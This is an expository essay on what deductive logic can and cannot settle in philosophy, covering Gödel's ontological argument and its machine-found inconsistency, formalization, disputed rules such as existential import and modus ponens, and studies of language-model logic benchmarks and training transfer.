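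Hartry Field avoids this conflict by replacing belief with degrees of confidence. His principle turns Adams's result into a requirement:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ sum of confidence in the *n* premises − (*n* − 1)

For the author's 300 claims, the right-hand side is 297 − 299 = −2, so Field's rule sets no minimum for her confidence that the whole book is correct. With a single premise, the rule requires her to be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. As with the rule that allows arguing backwards, she can satisfy Field's rule by raising her confidence in the conclusion or lowering her confidence in the premises.

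Part of the disagreement may come from people asking different questions. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes whether logic gives people directions, whether it sets a standard for evaluating their beliefs, and whether it gives grounds for praise and blame. A theorem with an impossibly long proof is a problem for the view that logic gives directions, because no one could follow those directions. It is less of a problem for the view that logic sets a standard, because a standard can apply even if no one fully meets it.

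Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency matters for its own sake. Suppose someone believes both a claim and its negation, and the evidence supports the claim. She could become consistent by dropping the claim and keeping the negation, but she would then hold the belief that the evidence counts against. A model that noticed and removed every contradiction in its views could make the same mistake many times.

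### How philosophers choose premises

Reflective equilibrium is an influential account of how people choose between conflicting claims. Nelson Goodman proposed it for logic. In his view, people justify a rule of inference by checking that it fits the particular inferences they accept, and justify a particular inference by checking that it fits the rules. If a rule and an inference conflict, they revise whichever they are less willing to keep.

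In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. In his version, people start from considered judgments, which they make calmly and without a personal stake in the answer. They then look for principles that explain these judgments, see what else the principles imply, and revise the judgments or the principles when the two conflict.

Suppose someone accepts the principle that we should always save as many lives as possible. It implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient if the patient's organs would save five others. Most people are sure this would be wrong, so they revise the principle, perhaps by adding that we may never kill one person to save others. But the new principle seems to forbid steering a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, which many people think is permissible. They can then change the principle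 again or decide they were wrong about the tram. They reach an equilibrium when their principles and judgments fit together and they see no reason for further changes.

The method may lead two people who start with different judgments to different equilibria, and someone who starts with prejudices may end up with a consistent set of prejudices. Rawls's followers, especially Norman Daniels, reply that people should also test their views against wider theories, for example about psychology or how societies work. Some philosophers think the method helps us understand our moral views and justify them to others, but doesn't show that they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* covers the main objections and versions of the method from outside ethics.

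Beisbart, Betz and Brun note in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) that almost no one had tried to state the method formally, and they offer a model that a computer can run. The model scores a position on how well its theory accounts for the person's judgments, how systematic the theory is, and how far the person has moved from their original judgments. A computer can work out what each theory implies, but someone still has to choose how much weight each part of the score gets.

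### What deduction contributes

Deduction can show that an argument fails or that a position is impossible, even though it can't determine which premises to start from. For example, some critics accuse Aristotle of arguing that because every action aims at some good, there is one good at which all actions aim. This argument is invalid for the same reason that "everyone admires someone" doesn't imply "there is someone whom everyone admires". Anyone who sees this can reject the argument without a theory of the good.

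Looking for a countermodel can also reveal a hidden premise. "Determinism is true, so no one is responsible" is invalid as it stands. One countermodel is a world where determinism is true and people are responsible even though they couldn't have done otherwise. To rule it out, the argument needs the premise that responsibility requires being able to act otherwise. Frankfurt denies this premise, so making it explicit shows people where they disagree.

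The most impressive example of what deduction can do in philosophy involves a contradiction that people had overlooked for decades.

### The computer analysis of Gödel's argument

The logician Kurt Gödel worked for many years on an argument for the existence of God. In 1970 he showed notes on it to another logician, Dana Scott, who presented a slightly modified version in a seminar. The argument relies on the idea of a positive property, which Gödel doesn't define but describes through axioms. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Gödel argues that such a being possibly exists and that, if it possibly exists, it necessarily exists.

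These are the parts of his 1970 manuscript that cause the trouble:

- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
- A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.
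- Necessary existence is a positive property.

Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself, so it is trivially true that anything that had it would have every other property too. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything. If anything had necessary existence, there would have to be something that isn't identical to itself. So nothing can have necessary existence, and it too trivially implies every property. But Gödel assumes that necessary existence is positive. It follows that every property and its negation are positive, which contradicts the first item on the list.

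Gödel had left out the condition that a thing must have its own essence. Scott included it because he found it natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that no one noticed the inconsistency until 2013, when an automatic theorem prover called Leo-II found it. Robert Adams, a philosopher who wrote an introduction to Gödel's notes, had seen that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, but he didn't point out that the axioms were inconsistent. Leo-II, which isn't a language model, found the problem by deduction alone, though the researchers then needed a lot of time to understand its proof.

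In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) describe two ways to repair the manuscript. One adds Scott's condition, and the other changes the meaning of "necessarily implies" so that impossible properties no longer imply everything. The conclusion follows with either repair, together with a footnote in which Gödel allows any number of positive properties to be combined into one. A program also confirmed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding an interpretation in which they are all true. The interpretation has one possible world, and the only being in it is God-like.

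The repaired argument is valid, but its axioms surprisingly imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have been different. This consequence is known as modal collapse. Many philosophers respond by rejecting an axiom, because they are more confident that some things could have been different than that all the axioms are true. On the usual understanding of "could", modal collapse also means that no one could have acted otherwise, which makes the free-will problem harder to escape. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed modal collapse. In a 2022 message to a mailing list, Benzmüller noted that other versions of the argument, by Melvin Fitting and by Anthony Anderson and Michael Gettings, avoid it.

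Another dispute is about what "positive" means. Benzmüller and Scott show that if we write the axioms for negative properties instead, we can prove that an evil being necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God-like one. The proof depends only on how the axioms relate properties to each other, so we need an argument about value to show that the properties labelled "positive" are good.

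Computer analysis has settled other questions, however. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) proved the results again in the proof checker Lean and recorded which assumptions each one uses. Gödel's derivation uses S5, a strong system for reasoning about necessity and possibility. Scott's version needs only part of S5, the assumption that if one possible world is possible relative to another, the reverse is also true. An objection to the rest of S5 therefore doesn't affect Scott's conclusion.

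Critics still disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Koons, in *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof*, thinks that two of the best-known critics, Howard Sobel and Anthony Anderson, both misdiagnosed its failure. He proposes a repair but doesn't think the repaired argument proves by itself that God exists. Oppy (1996), in *Godelian Ontological Arguments*, raises an objection that he says doesn't depend on the details of the argument's formulation, so repairing a definition wouldn't answer it. Benzmüller and Scott say that whether Gödel's axioms are convincing is still controversial.

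## Putting arguments into logical form, and disputes about logic itself

Gödel wrote his argument as a list of axioms and definitions, which made it fairly easy to give to a program. Most philosophers write in ordinary prose, so someone has to translate their arguments into a formal language before a program can check them. This translation, called formalization, is often harder in philosophy than the deduction that follows.

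*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) divides formalization into two steps, choosing a vocabulary and writing sentences in it, and tests only the second. For a sentence like "Tom likes every cat that is red", the model was given symbols for Tom, liking, cats and redness, and had to produce the formula. Chat models, including OpenAI's small o3-mini, did this well.

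The choice of vocabulary is harder to grade. To formalize "Every country located in the EU is an EU country", one person might use separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU, while another might use a single predicate for both. Both choices are defensible, but they make different arguments valid. If France is a country in the EU, then France is a country, but a prover can infer this only if the predicates are separate. Brunello and colleagues later audited FOLIO, where 17.8% of entries contain an ambiguous sentence. They saw no principled reason to prefer a finer or coarser vocabulary unless the context provides one.

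Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a sentence means "all" or "some" either. "A turtle has a shell" is about turtles in general, but "A child plays with a toy in a playground" is probably about one child. The instructions for people checking MALLS, another set of translations, allowed either "all" or "some" in such sentences, and some of the resulting formulas have the wrong meaning.

The same problem affects arguments in ethics. Someone might argue that lying is wrong and that praising a present you dislike is lying, so praising it is wrong. If "lying is wrong" means that every lie is wrong, the argument is valid, but anyone who would lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding will reject the premise. If it means that lies are usually wrong, the premise is more plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. To formalize the argument, we have to decide which claim the speaker is making,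 and that may depend on which one we think a sensible person would defend.

### One word in two senses

An old example of the fallacy of equivocation, which is using one word in two senses, is the argument that only man is rational, no woman is a man, and so no woman is rational. The first premise is plausible only if "man" means human being, and the second only if it means male. The argument comes out valid if we use one predicate for "man", but it is invalid if we use a separate predicate for each sense.

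Everyone knows that "man" has these two senses. In philosophy, people often disagree about whether a word has two senses at all. For example, two of the last section's four claims about free will support this argument:

1. If determinism is true, no one can ever act otherwise than they do.
2. People are responsible for an action only if they can act otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, no one is responsible for anything.

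In a strict sense, people can do something only if the past and the laws of nature leave it open. In the looser sense that Moore suggested, they can do anything they would do if they chose to.

| Sense of "can" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Is the argument valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict in both premises | True | Disputed | Yes |
| Loose in both premises | False | Plausible to many | Yes |
| Strict in premise 1, loose in premise 2 | True | Plausible to many | No |

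A compatibilist may say that the argument seems convincing only because we switch senses of "can" between the premises. An opponent may reply that there is no switch, because the strict sense is what matters for responsibility. We side with the opponent if we formalize "can" with one symbol, and with the compatibilist if we use two. A program could instantly check whether either version is valid, but the result wouldn't show which version we should use.

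### Whether "all unicorns" implies that there are unicorns

People who design logic tests also have to take sides on questions about logic itself. One is whether "all A are B" implies that some As exist, an implication logicians call existential import. It decides whether this syllogism is valid: all hairy animals are mammals, all unicorns are hairy animals, so some unicorns are mammals. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, assumes that the categories have members, so it counts the syllogism as valid. In modern first-order logic, "all unicorns are hairy animals" means only that if something is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal, which is true if there are no unicorns. The premises can therefore be true and the conclusion false in a world without unicorns, which makes the syllogism invalid.

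Syllogisms come in 256 forms, depending on whether each of the three sentences uses "all", "no", "some" or "some … not", and on how the terms are arranged. Of these, 24 are valid in traditional logic but only 15 in modern logic.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, gave models 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, all in one of the 24 forms. They then marked the same answers by both standards. These are some of the average scores:

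| Model | Traditional answers | Modern answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 90.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 67.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100.0% |

Every syllogism in the test is valid by the traditional standard, so a model that always answers "valid" gets full marks. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, gave that answer almost every time and outscored GPT-5 by that standard. GPT-5 accepted the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic and rejected the other nine every time. Its score of 62.5% (15 out of 24) therefore reflects the convention it follows rather than how well it reasons.

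Zang and colleagues describe the move towards modern logic as a move towards more rigorous reasoning, but traditional logic can be just as rigorous if people state its assumption. In English, Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched between the two conventions, following one or the other almost perfectly depending on whether the category in question had any members.

Test designers still disagree about which convention to use. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on syllogisms, uses the traditional one. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used a prover that follows the modern one, and so had to add a sentence like "some A are B" wherever the problem needed it. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also counts any syllogism with contradictory premises as valid, as classical logic does.

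### McGee's counterexample to modus ponens

It is hard to think of a safer rule than *modus ponens*, which takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", but McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argues that it sometimes fails. Shortly before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. John Anderson, the only other Republican in the race, was a distant third. McGee's argument goes roughly as follows:

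1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both premises. But they had no reason to believe the conclusion, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. We can't respond as Moore did to the sceptic, by rejecting a premise, because both premises still seem right after we have seen the conclusion.

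Suppose Reagan had an 80% chance of winning, Carter 19% and Anderson 1%. The first premise is certain and the second is 81% likely. By Adams's result from the last section, the conclusion of a valid argument with these premises must be at least 81% likely. But if Reagan doesn't win, the chance that Anderson does is only 5%.

McGee concludes that *modus ponens* can fail when the "then" part of a conditional is itself a conditional, though he still thinks it holds for simple conditionals. Other philosophers defend the rule but disagree about whether the problem lies in the meaning of "if", in some other ambiguity or in our idea of validity.

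One way to avoid this problem is to treat "if" as the material conditional, which is true unless the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is 81% likely. But Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that experts almost universally reject this account of ordinary "if". It would mean that "No student will fail if she studies hard" implies that every student will study hard. This account still has defenders, and *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) applies it to conditionals that state general regularities.

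Others think the argument equivocates. According to Lo Guercio and Rubin's *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (2024), E. J. Lowe thought that the second "if" in the first premise was material and the one in the conclusion wasn't, in which case the argument would not be an instance of *modus ponens*. Lo Guercio and Rubin themselves locate the equivocation in "a Republican", which has to mean "some Republican or other" in the first premise but which people may take to mean Reagan in the second. They add that "if Reagan doesn't win" suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether he will, so the conclusion sounds odd from someone who has just predicted his victory.

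McGee has another example that doesn't mention Republicans. Uncle Otto is digging in his backyard, where he has a very small chance of finding gold and an equally small chance of finding silver. If he doesn't find gold, then if he strikes it rich, it will be by finding silver. He almost certainly won't find gold. But we can't conclude that if he strikes it rich, it will be by finding silver. So the ambiguity of "a Republican" can't be the whole explanation, although Lo Guercio and Rubin argue that versions of the election argument without the phrase have similar problems.

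Justin Bledin defends *modus ponens* by redefining validity. On his view, an argument is valid if any body of information that establishes the premises also establishes the conclusion. If we knew for certain that a Republican would win, we could rule out Carter, and the conclusion would follow. But the polls only made a Republican victory likely. Defending the rule this way means accepting that a valid argument can take us from likely premises to an unlikely conclusion.

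McGee also describes a way to keep *modus ponens* in the formal language by changing the translation. We could translate the first premise as "if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will". The formal argument is then invalid, but it is no longer an instance of *modus ponens*. McGee thinks the choice between changing the logic and changing the translation can be somewhat arbitrary.

Even if everyone agreed on what "if" means, there might be no complete set of rules for it. On Robert Stalnaker's influential theory, "if p, then q" is true when q is true in the possible situation most similar to the actual one in which p is true. *Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable* (Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss, 2026) proves that if we add "all" and "some" to this theory, no program can list all its valid sentences, although a program can do this for ordinary first-order logic.

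### Vagueness and the liar paradox

Vague words cause trouble even for simple conditionals. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if we apply *modus ponens* 9,999 times, we conclude that a single grain is a heap. Some philosophers respond that truth comes in degrees. Each step is then very slightly less than true, and the small losses add up. Others say that some claims about borderline cases are neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson keeps classical logic and accepts that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, although we can't know that number. People use similar reasoning in ethics when they argue that a fertilized egg is already a person because human development has no sharp dividing line.

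The liar paradox comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it is. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it seems we could use this sentence to prove that 1 = 2.

Graham Priest accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false, and denies that a contradiction implies every sentence. He therefore has to give up the rule that takes us from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", because if A is both true and false, both premises are true even when B is only false. Hartry Field instead gives up the classical law that either a sentence or its negation must hold. Alfred Tarski kept classical logic and held that a consistent formal language can't contain its own word for "true".

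### Language models on "if", "might" and "must"

In 2024, Holliday and colleagues tested 29 language models on arguments with "if", "might" and "must". They reported results separately for inferences that experts agree about and those they dispute. On the undisputed inferences, no model scored above 90% when it had to answer immediately. Almost all the models accepted arguments like "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs, so they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs", which is wrong if we don't know where they are.

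Some models gave inconsistent answers on the disputed inferences. Several rejected this argument: if Mary was at the wedding, Sue must have been there; Sue might not have been there; so Mary wasn't there. The same models accepted it when the second premise was "it's not the case that Sue must have been there". They also accepted the inference from "might not" to "not must", so their answers conflict whichever theory of "must" is right.

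The best models also accepted McGee's pattern when they answered immediately, and most still often accepted it after reasoning step by step. Holliday and colleagues asked whether the conclusion must be likely if the first premise is certain and the second likely. Even someone who defends *modus ponens* as Bledin does can agree that the answer is no, so the dispute over *modus ponens* need not extend to this question.

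Newer models have done much better on a related test, as long as they could reason first. Logicians usually take "it must be that p" to mean that p is true in every accessible world, meaning every world that is possible relative to the current one. "It might be that p" means that p is true in at least one accessible world. So which arguments are valid depends on which worlds are accessible from which. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave models the same problem twice, with different rules for which worlds are accessible or which objects exist in each world.

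For example, suppose an alarm is sounding. If accessibility is symmetric, it follows that it must be the case that the alarm might be sounding, because from every accessible world we can get back to this one, where the alarm is sounding. This doesn't follow if accessibility is only transitive, meaning that any world we can reach in two steps we can also reach in one, because we may not be able to get back from a world we can reach.

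Andrieu and Sileo counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs, and a model that ignored the rules would get none. A model that used only the rules, and not the problem, could get 50%.

| Model | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
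| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 88.1% |

All the models except the last answered without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 lost many of its points because its answers were not in the required format. When both answers in a pair were readable, it got 90% of the pairs right.

DeepSeek V4 Flash could therefore usually follow whichever logic the prompt specified if it had room to reason. In philosophy, people have to work out for themselves which rules are right. For example, Scott's version of Gödel's argument needs accessibility to be symmetric, and a critic can ask whether real possibility works that way. A model with a perfect score on this test could work out what follows from either answer, but the score wouldn't show whether it could judge which answer is right.

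### Scores where the right answer is in dispute

When experts disagree about an inference, a test designer can use people's ordinary judgments as the answer key. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) did this with 25 models and 313 people in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one story, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, and Paul doesn't mow it. The official answer is that he doesn't get the money, because people normally take "if" in such a promise to mean "only if". In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John isn't hungry. The official answer is that there is pizza.

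In classical logic, neither answer follows. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, kept to the classical reading and scored badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the official answer to 11% of the questions like the one about the lawn and 3% of those like the one about the pizza. These scores show that the model interprets "if" differently from most people, not that it reasons badly. People gave the official answer only 57% of the time on the pizza questions.

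*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four other models on words such as "may" and "must" in their moral sense. In the standard logic of obligation, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong. In the same logic, "You may eat an apple or a banana" doesn't imply "You may eat an apple", although it sounds as if it should. The answer key matches intuition in both cases, so a model that followed the standard logic perfectly would lose points.

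The models also lost points because of how questions were worded. GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". The official answer is that it does, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. But "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, so GPT-4o's answer was reasonable.

Researchers can find some mistakes without deciding which of the disputed inferences about "may" are valid, by looking for combinations of accepted inferences that lead to absurd conclusions. The models tended to accept the step from "You may do A" to "You may do A or B", and also from "You may do A or B" to "You may do A". The order of A and B shouldn't matter, so anyone who accepts both steps can go from "You may borrow my pen" to "You may borrow my pen or steal my car", and then to "You may steal my car".

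Even consistency can be hard to establish. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) argue that GPT-5 has a consistent way of judging probabilities, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a study of inferences with "probably", reports conflicting results.

### How many arguments the disputes affect

Most philosophical arguments probably don't depend on any of the disputed rules. McGee doesn't dispute *modus ponens* for simple conditionals. Traditional and modern logicians agree about 15 forms of syllogism, and they agree about the other nine if we add a premise saying that the relevant category has members. Philosophers who reject a classical rule because of heaps or the liar paradox usually still rely on it where neither problem arises. Nearly everyone accepts the steps in the arguments about factory farming and determinism. A model that has mastered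 classical logic can therefore check the deductive part of most arguments it is likely to meet.

This is a good reply to the worry about rival logics, though the disputed inferences are probably more common in philosophy than in most subjects, because philosophers often argue about what is possible, what would have happened and what people ought to do. The reply doesn't help with formalization, because a word can change its meaning even in an argument that uses only the safest rules. In the argument about determinism, both sides accept that the conclusion follows if "can" has the same meaning throughout, but they disagree about whether its meaning stays the same.

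## Whether practice at logic improves other reasoning

Developers give reasoning models far more practice at logic than any student gets. If that practice also made the models better at other kinds of reasoning, a high logic score could be a sign of good philosophical judgment, even though deduction alone isn't enough to choose premises or settle what a word means.

Psychologists call it transfer when training on one task improves performance on another. It ranges from near transfer, between similar tasks such as knights-and-knaves puzzles with three characters and puzzles with five, to far transfer, between dissimilar tasks such as those puzzles and an essay about free will.

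To measure transfer in a language model, researchers test it on several subjects, train it on one of them and test it again. An improvement on the other subjects could be transfer, but almost any training can also raise scores by teaching a model to follow instructions, finish in time and put its answer where the marking program can find it. Researchers can test for transfer better by also training a second copy of the model in the same way on something else. If logic training raises a maths score by 10 points and history training raises it by 8, only about 2 points come from logic in particular.

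### From one logical skill to another

People can judge whether an argument is valid by translating it into symbols and looking for a countermodel, so practice at both should help with judging validity. Rabern and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 100,000 translations, another on 100,000 countermodels and a third on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained or lost.

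| Training | Translation | Countermodels | Judging validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | +80.7 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Countermodels | −3.0 | +15.7 | −6.4 |
| Both | +84.0 | +25.6 | −5.7 |

Every copy improved at what it had practised and got slightly worse at judging validity. The only hint of transfer was that the copy trained on both sets improved more on countermodels than the copy trained on countermodels alone. But the copies were trained to reproduce finished answers, not by reinforcement learning, and nothing in the training encouraged them to look for a countermodel when asked about validity.

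Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained four copies on 5,000 problems each. One copy got mathematics, one got multiple-choice science questions, one got knights-and-knaves puzzles, and one got a mixture of 36 other kinds of puzzle. These are the gains in percentage points:

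| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The copy that practised knights and knaves reached 97.7% on new puzzles of that kind, while the copies that practised mathematics and science reached only 30.3% and 25.9%. The 97.7% does not show that the first copy had become good at logic, because its score on the other puzzles rose from 2.8% to just 6.2%, and practice at mathematics helped with those puzzles about as much.

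Practice at one kind of logic puzzle can make a model worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles. Its score on that kind of puzzle rose from 10.1% to 99.1%, but its score on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles fell from 31.5% to 17.9%. Training on 2,400 grid puzzles from another source raised the ZebraLogic score, but only to 36.2%.

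Varied practice may make near transfer easier to get. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from the same category. They tried five categories, not including logic, and scores rose in all of them, by 2.0 points (pattern recognition) to 11.7 points (algebra).

### From logic to mathematics, science and code

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, practice on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the model's mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as practice at mathematics itself. But science practice raised the score by 20.8 points, so at most a few points of the gain from the puzzles are due to logic in particular. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics when it learned to predict text, and that reinforcement learning on almost any subject brings out its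 mathematical ability.

Part of the gain may come from the model learning to give answers the marking program can read, rather than from better mathematics. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a readable answer. After logic training it scored 21.5%, which is still worse than guessing. The starting score also depends heavily on how researchers run a test. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model scored about 40% on the mathematics test before logic training and 60.6% after it. In another 2026 study, the same model scored 71.6% on the same test before any training.

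Li and colleagues found that a model's performance can depend heavily on the prompt format used in training. After knights-and-knaves training, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% on a mathematics test when the questions came with the same surrounding instructions as in training, but 1.8% with the instructions that Qwen models normally use. The same model took both tests, so the lower score doesn't show that it had lost its mathematical ability.

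The experiments started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version trained only to predict text and an instruct version also trained to follow instructions. When the format stayed the same, training on puzzles often helped with mathematics and had mixed effects on code.

| Version and training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 56.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% |
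| Base, knights and knaves | 68.4% | 60.4% | 51.8% |
| Base, both kinds of puzzle | 67.6% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| Instruct, before training | 69.0% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Instruct, knights and knaves | 73.2% | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Instruct, both kinds of puzzle | 72.4% | 80.5% | 62.0% |

The mathematics gain is much smaller for the instruct version, which had less to learn about answering questions. Training on grid puzzles alone did not improve its MATH500 score (69.4%), and it lowered the model's score from 24.4% to 2.5% on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Li and colleagues think the model had adapted too closely to the fixed layout of the grid puzzles.

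Training on several kinds of puzzle may work better than training on one. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds, including sudoku and knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the model's average over seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on zebra puzzles alone lowered the average slightly, to 44.0%. But the whole net gain from the seven kinds came from three of the tests, two of which have only 30 and 40 problems. On MATH, a much larger test, the score rose by less than one point.

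Stojanovski and colleagues offer the best evidence that logic training can have benefits beyond those of training on other tasks. It raised their model's score on problems about graphs (networks of points and connections) from 19.8% to 28.9%, whereas training on games raised it only to 22.5%. On pattern recognition, though, logic training raised the score from 11.6% to 24.9%, and training on games raised it almost as much, to 24.7%. Logic training had little effect on algorithmic problems (+2.9 points) or games (−0.8 points).

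### From checked answers to open-ended conversation

A program can check answers to mathematics, code and graph problems, but mostly not to philosophical questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on whether training transfers between these two kinds of problem. Companies usually train models on mathematics with a verifier, which checks the final answer, and on conversation with a reward model, which scores the whole response. If the two kinds of training have different effects, either the prompts or the reward could be responsible, so Yin and colleagues varied them separately.

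They again trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts and with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering, with some business, economics and history) or ordinary chat requests. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them.

The two right-hand columns of the table show scores on two tests of conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model, and a higher score means the judge prefers the model's responses more often.

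| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

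What the model practised and which reward it got made little difference to its performance in mathematics and code. The copy trained on chat requests, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics or statistics, did about as well on MATH500 as the copy trained on competition problems. The untrained model's mistakes suggest that these gains were real, since most were errors in reasoning and only 1.8% of its answers failed because of their format.

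Conversation scores, by contrast, rose a long way with a verifier and then levelled off. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the same kind of verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests, no better than the copies trained on 5,000 questions. With the reward model, scores kept rising as the prompts became more like conversation. The prompts mattered as well as the reward model, which added little on mathematics prompts, where responses differ in few ways that people care about.

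Even the initial rise under the verifier may have had little to do with better reasoning about open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the untrained model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with a verifier. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%.

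The order of training mattered too. When the chat-trained copy then practised mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. So practice on checkable problems can undo some of what a model learned in earlier training.

The chat-trained copy stayed ahead on both tests after adjusting for length, one of the superficial features that the reward model and the AI judge might both score highly. It also stayed ahead when a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked the responses, although this judge was much harsher and gave it only 21.9% on AlpacaEval.

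In this study, "open-ended" covers any request without a single reference answer, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong or one from a teacher planning a science project. Many responses to these would be fine, and the best one depends on what the person wants. Open philosophical questions are hard for another reason, since there is no agreed way to find the answer. A judge might prefer an essay on free will because it is clear and thorough, without noticing that it depends on a weak premise. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of philosophical judgment.

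The study also included no logic puzzles, and the models answered without extended reasoning. It still gives a reason to doubt that rewarding correct final answers improves everything else a response needs.

### Courses in logic

People have argued about transfer in humans since antiquity. Plato recommended arithmetic because he thought it made even slow people quicker, and medieval teachers added logic to the subjects meant to train the mind. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) reviews how psychologists turned against this idea. In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike found that practice at estimating the areas of rectangles barely helped people with rectangles of a different size and shape.

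Much of the later research uses a task that the psychologist Peter Wason invented. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Few people get this right, but people easily solve a problem with the same structure about sales receipts, where the rule is that any receipt for more than $20 must have a signature on the back.

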